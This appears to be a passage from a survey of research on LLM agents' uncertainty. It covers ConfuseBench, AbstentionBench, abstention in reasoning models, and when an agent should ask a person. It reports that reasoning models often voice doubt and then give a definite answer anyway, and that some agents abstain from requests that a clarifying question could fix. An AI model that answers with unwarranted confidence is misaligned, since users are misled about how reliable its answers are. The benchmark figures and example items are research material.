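The models could choose any of the three remedies, and GPT-4o played the user. The table shows how often each model correctly identified the source, overall and for each kind of case.

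| Model | All cases | Ambiguous question | Missing documents | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 70% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 76% | 19% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 91% | 7% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 85% | 12% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3-70B | 41% | 97% | 12% | 2% |

The best model was right in just over half the cases. A model that always gave ambiguity as the reason would have been right in 38%, since 50 of every 130 cases were ambiguous. The reported results may be too high, because the figures for each kind of case imply an overall accuracy of about 46% for Qwen2.5-72B and 41% for GPT-4o.

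The most common mistake was to ask the user when the problem was in the documents. In one example, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the search has returned a page about London. The model asks, "Are you referring to London?" Searching again would be better. Models also seldom said that a question was too hard for them, and often just rephrased it.

Su and Cardie found that models almost never ask, which seems to conflict with this result. But their models were trying to answer a question, while the models in ConfuseBench had to choose a remedy for a problem. A model can evidently ask too little in one setting and too much in the other. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes a progression from abstaining to diagnosing the source of a doubt to asking questions that reduce it, but in ConfuseBench more asking was often a sign of poor diagnosis.

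Liu, Peng and colleagues improved the results by having the model write a follow-up question before it chose a remedy. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model needs to reason further. Otherwise, the method supplies a made-up answer to the follow-up and asks the model for a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city are you referring to?" and the made-up answer is "New York", the model can easily answer "London", so it should ask the user. If the follow-up is a factual question, the model tends to repeat the made-up answer because it lacks the knowledge to give another, so it should search.

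With this method, GPT-4o's reported accuracy rose from 49% to 61%, and its average answer score from 0.68 to 0.76. But the model now recognised 62% of the cases with missing documents and only 36% of the ambiguous ones, so the method partly replaced one bias with another. An agent using this method might search the customer database for the meaning of "old" when only the user could explain it.

Li and colleagues later compared two ways of choosing between asking, checking and acting at 240 steps of airline service. Prompting Qwen3-8B to choose gave an average F1 of 54% over the three choices, while calculating the two kinds of uncertainty and applying tuned thresholds gave 74%. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, a 2026 audit of agents, concludes that a single confidence score is enough to detect uncertainty but not to identify its type. Models gave low confidence both to requests that a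 question could fix and to requests they had no means of carrying out. They abstained from both, partly because the audit's rule turned low confidence into abstention whatever the cause.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that tests only whether models hold back from answering. It combines 20 collections, with more than 35,000 questions in six categories. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer directly. The last column is an inference about what an agent could do.

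| Category | Example | Recall | Response open to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% | Explain that nobody knows yet |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds | 53% | Correct the premise |
| Out-of-date knowledge | A television series' current audience score | 95% | Look it up |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no agreed answer | 73% | Set out the main views |
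| Missing context | A passage that leaves out the answer | 69% | Find the detail, or ask whoever has it |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% | Ask which team |

The benchmark gives equal credit for "I don't know", a caveat and a clarifying question, so a model can score well on unclear intent without asking the user anything. For out-of-date knowledge, the highest score in the table reflects behaviour that would be unhelpful in an agent with web access. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which reuses 8,220 of the prompts, also points out that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable.

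Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Training models to reason made them worse at it. Recall fell from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, and from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its reasoning version. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which fits these figures only if it means percentage points.

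The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same behaviour in DeepSeek-Reasoner on tests that penalised wrong answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers. More reasoning generally made abstention worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

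*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in newer open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The researchers compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. Overall, the ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning models did worse. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. The researchers therefore trained four small models with a reward for the right outcome and a penalty for reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. This suggests that the problem comes from what the training rewards, not from reasoning itself. The models had between 4 and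 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Choosing a source or always asking a person

If models often choose the wrong remedy, it might be better to send every doubt to a person. Suppose half of an agent's doubts concern the user's meaning and half concern a fact. As before, asking a question adds a loss of 1, a look-up adds 0.5, and an unresolved doubt adds an expected loss of 3. An agent that always chooses the right remedy has an average loss of 0.75. If it chooses wrongly with probability e and then acts anyway, its average loss is 0.75 + 3e.

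| Rule | Wrong source 50% of the time | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a source, then act | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Choose a source, and try the other if the doubt remains | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Always ask a user who knows only what they want | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Always ask a person who can settle either doubt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that acts after one attempt has to choose the right source about 92% of the time to do better than the person who can settle everything. If it tries the other source when the first doesn't help, its first choice needs to be right only two thirds of the time. Letting an agent recover from a wrong choice may therefore be easier than making its first choice more accurate.

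Higher stakes strengthen the case for asking a reliable person. If an unresolved doubt had an expected loss of 300 instead of 3, an agent that acted after one attempt would do better than one that asked only if it chose wrongly in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 cases. But if the person settled only 90% of doubts, perhaps because they had stopped reading the requests, the average loss from always asking would be 1 + 0.1 × 300 = 31. Acting after one attempt would then be better than asking at any error rate below about 10%.

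The rule also needs a score that shows when to ask. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images and documents. The best threshold for the probability of a model's answer, 0.98 or 0.99, made the model abstain from every question, so an agent using such a score would send every task to the person.

Li and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. The table shows the share of customer-service tasks that Qwen3-8B completed under each rule, averaged over retail and airline service.

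| Rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 17.4% |
| Ask the user to confirm each change to the data | 20.9% |
| Check the world only | 22.9% |
| Ask the user only | 25.2% |
| Prompt a model to choose between them | 25.8% |
| Choose by measured uncertainty | 28.2% |

Choosing by measured uncertainty did best, but only by 3 percentage points over asking the user. With 165 tasks, each run three times, that difference could be chance. The agent limited to asking the user could still make ordinary look-ups as part of its work, so it wasn't a true test of asking about everything. How the agent worded its questions mattered at least as much. When an untrained model wrote the questions and the method of choosing stayed the same, the share fell from 28.2% to 22.5%.

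The method also needs about 30 model calls for each decision, and its thresholds don't transfer well between models. Retuning them for GLM-4-32B raised that model's success rate from 33.3% to 37.0%.

The simpler rule of always asking is the better choice when a person who can settle most doubts is available, the requests are few enough to read carefully, and a mistake would be serious. A company's database administrator supervising one migration might be such a case. The rule is a worse choice when the person knows only what they want, because most of the agent's doubts may be about facts, which the person can't settle.

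In that case, another simple rule may be enough, which is to look things up first and ask the user only if the doubt remains. If 89% of doubts concern facts, as in Li and colleagues' sample, and the other losses stay the same, an agent following this rule has an average loss of 0.61. An agent that always chooses the right source has an average loss of 0.55, so perfect diagnosis would add little. The rule does require the agent to notice when a look-up hasn't answered its question.
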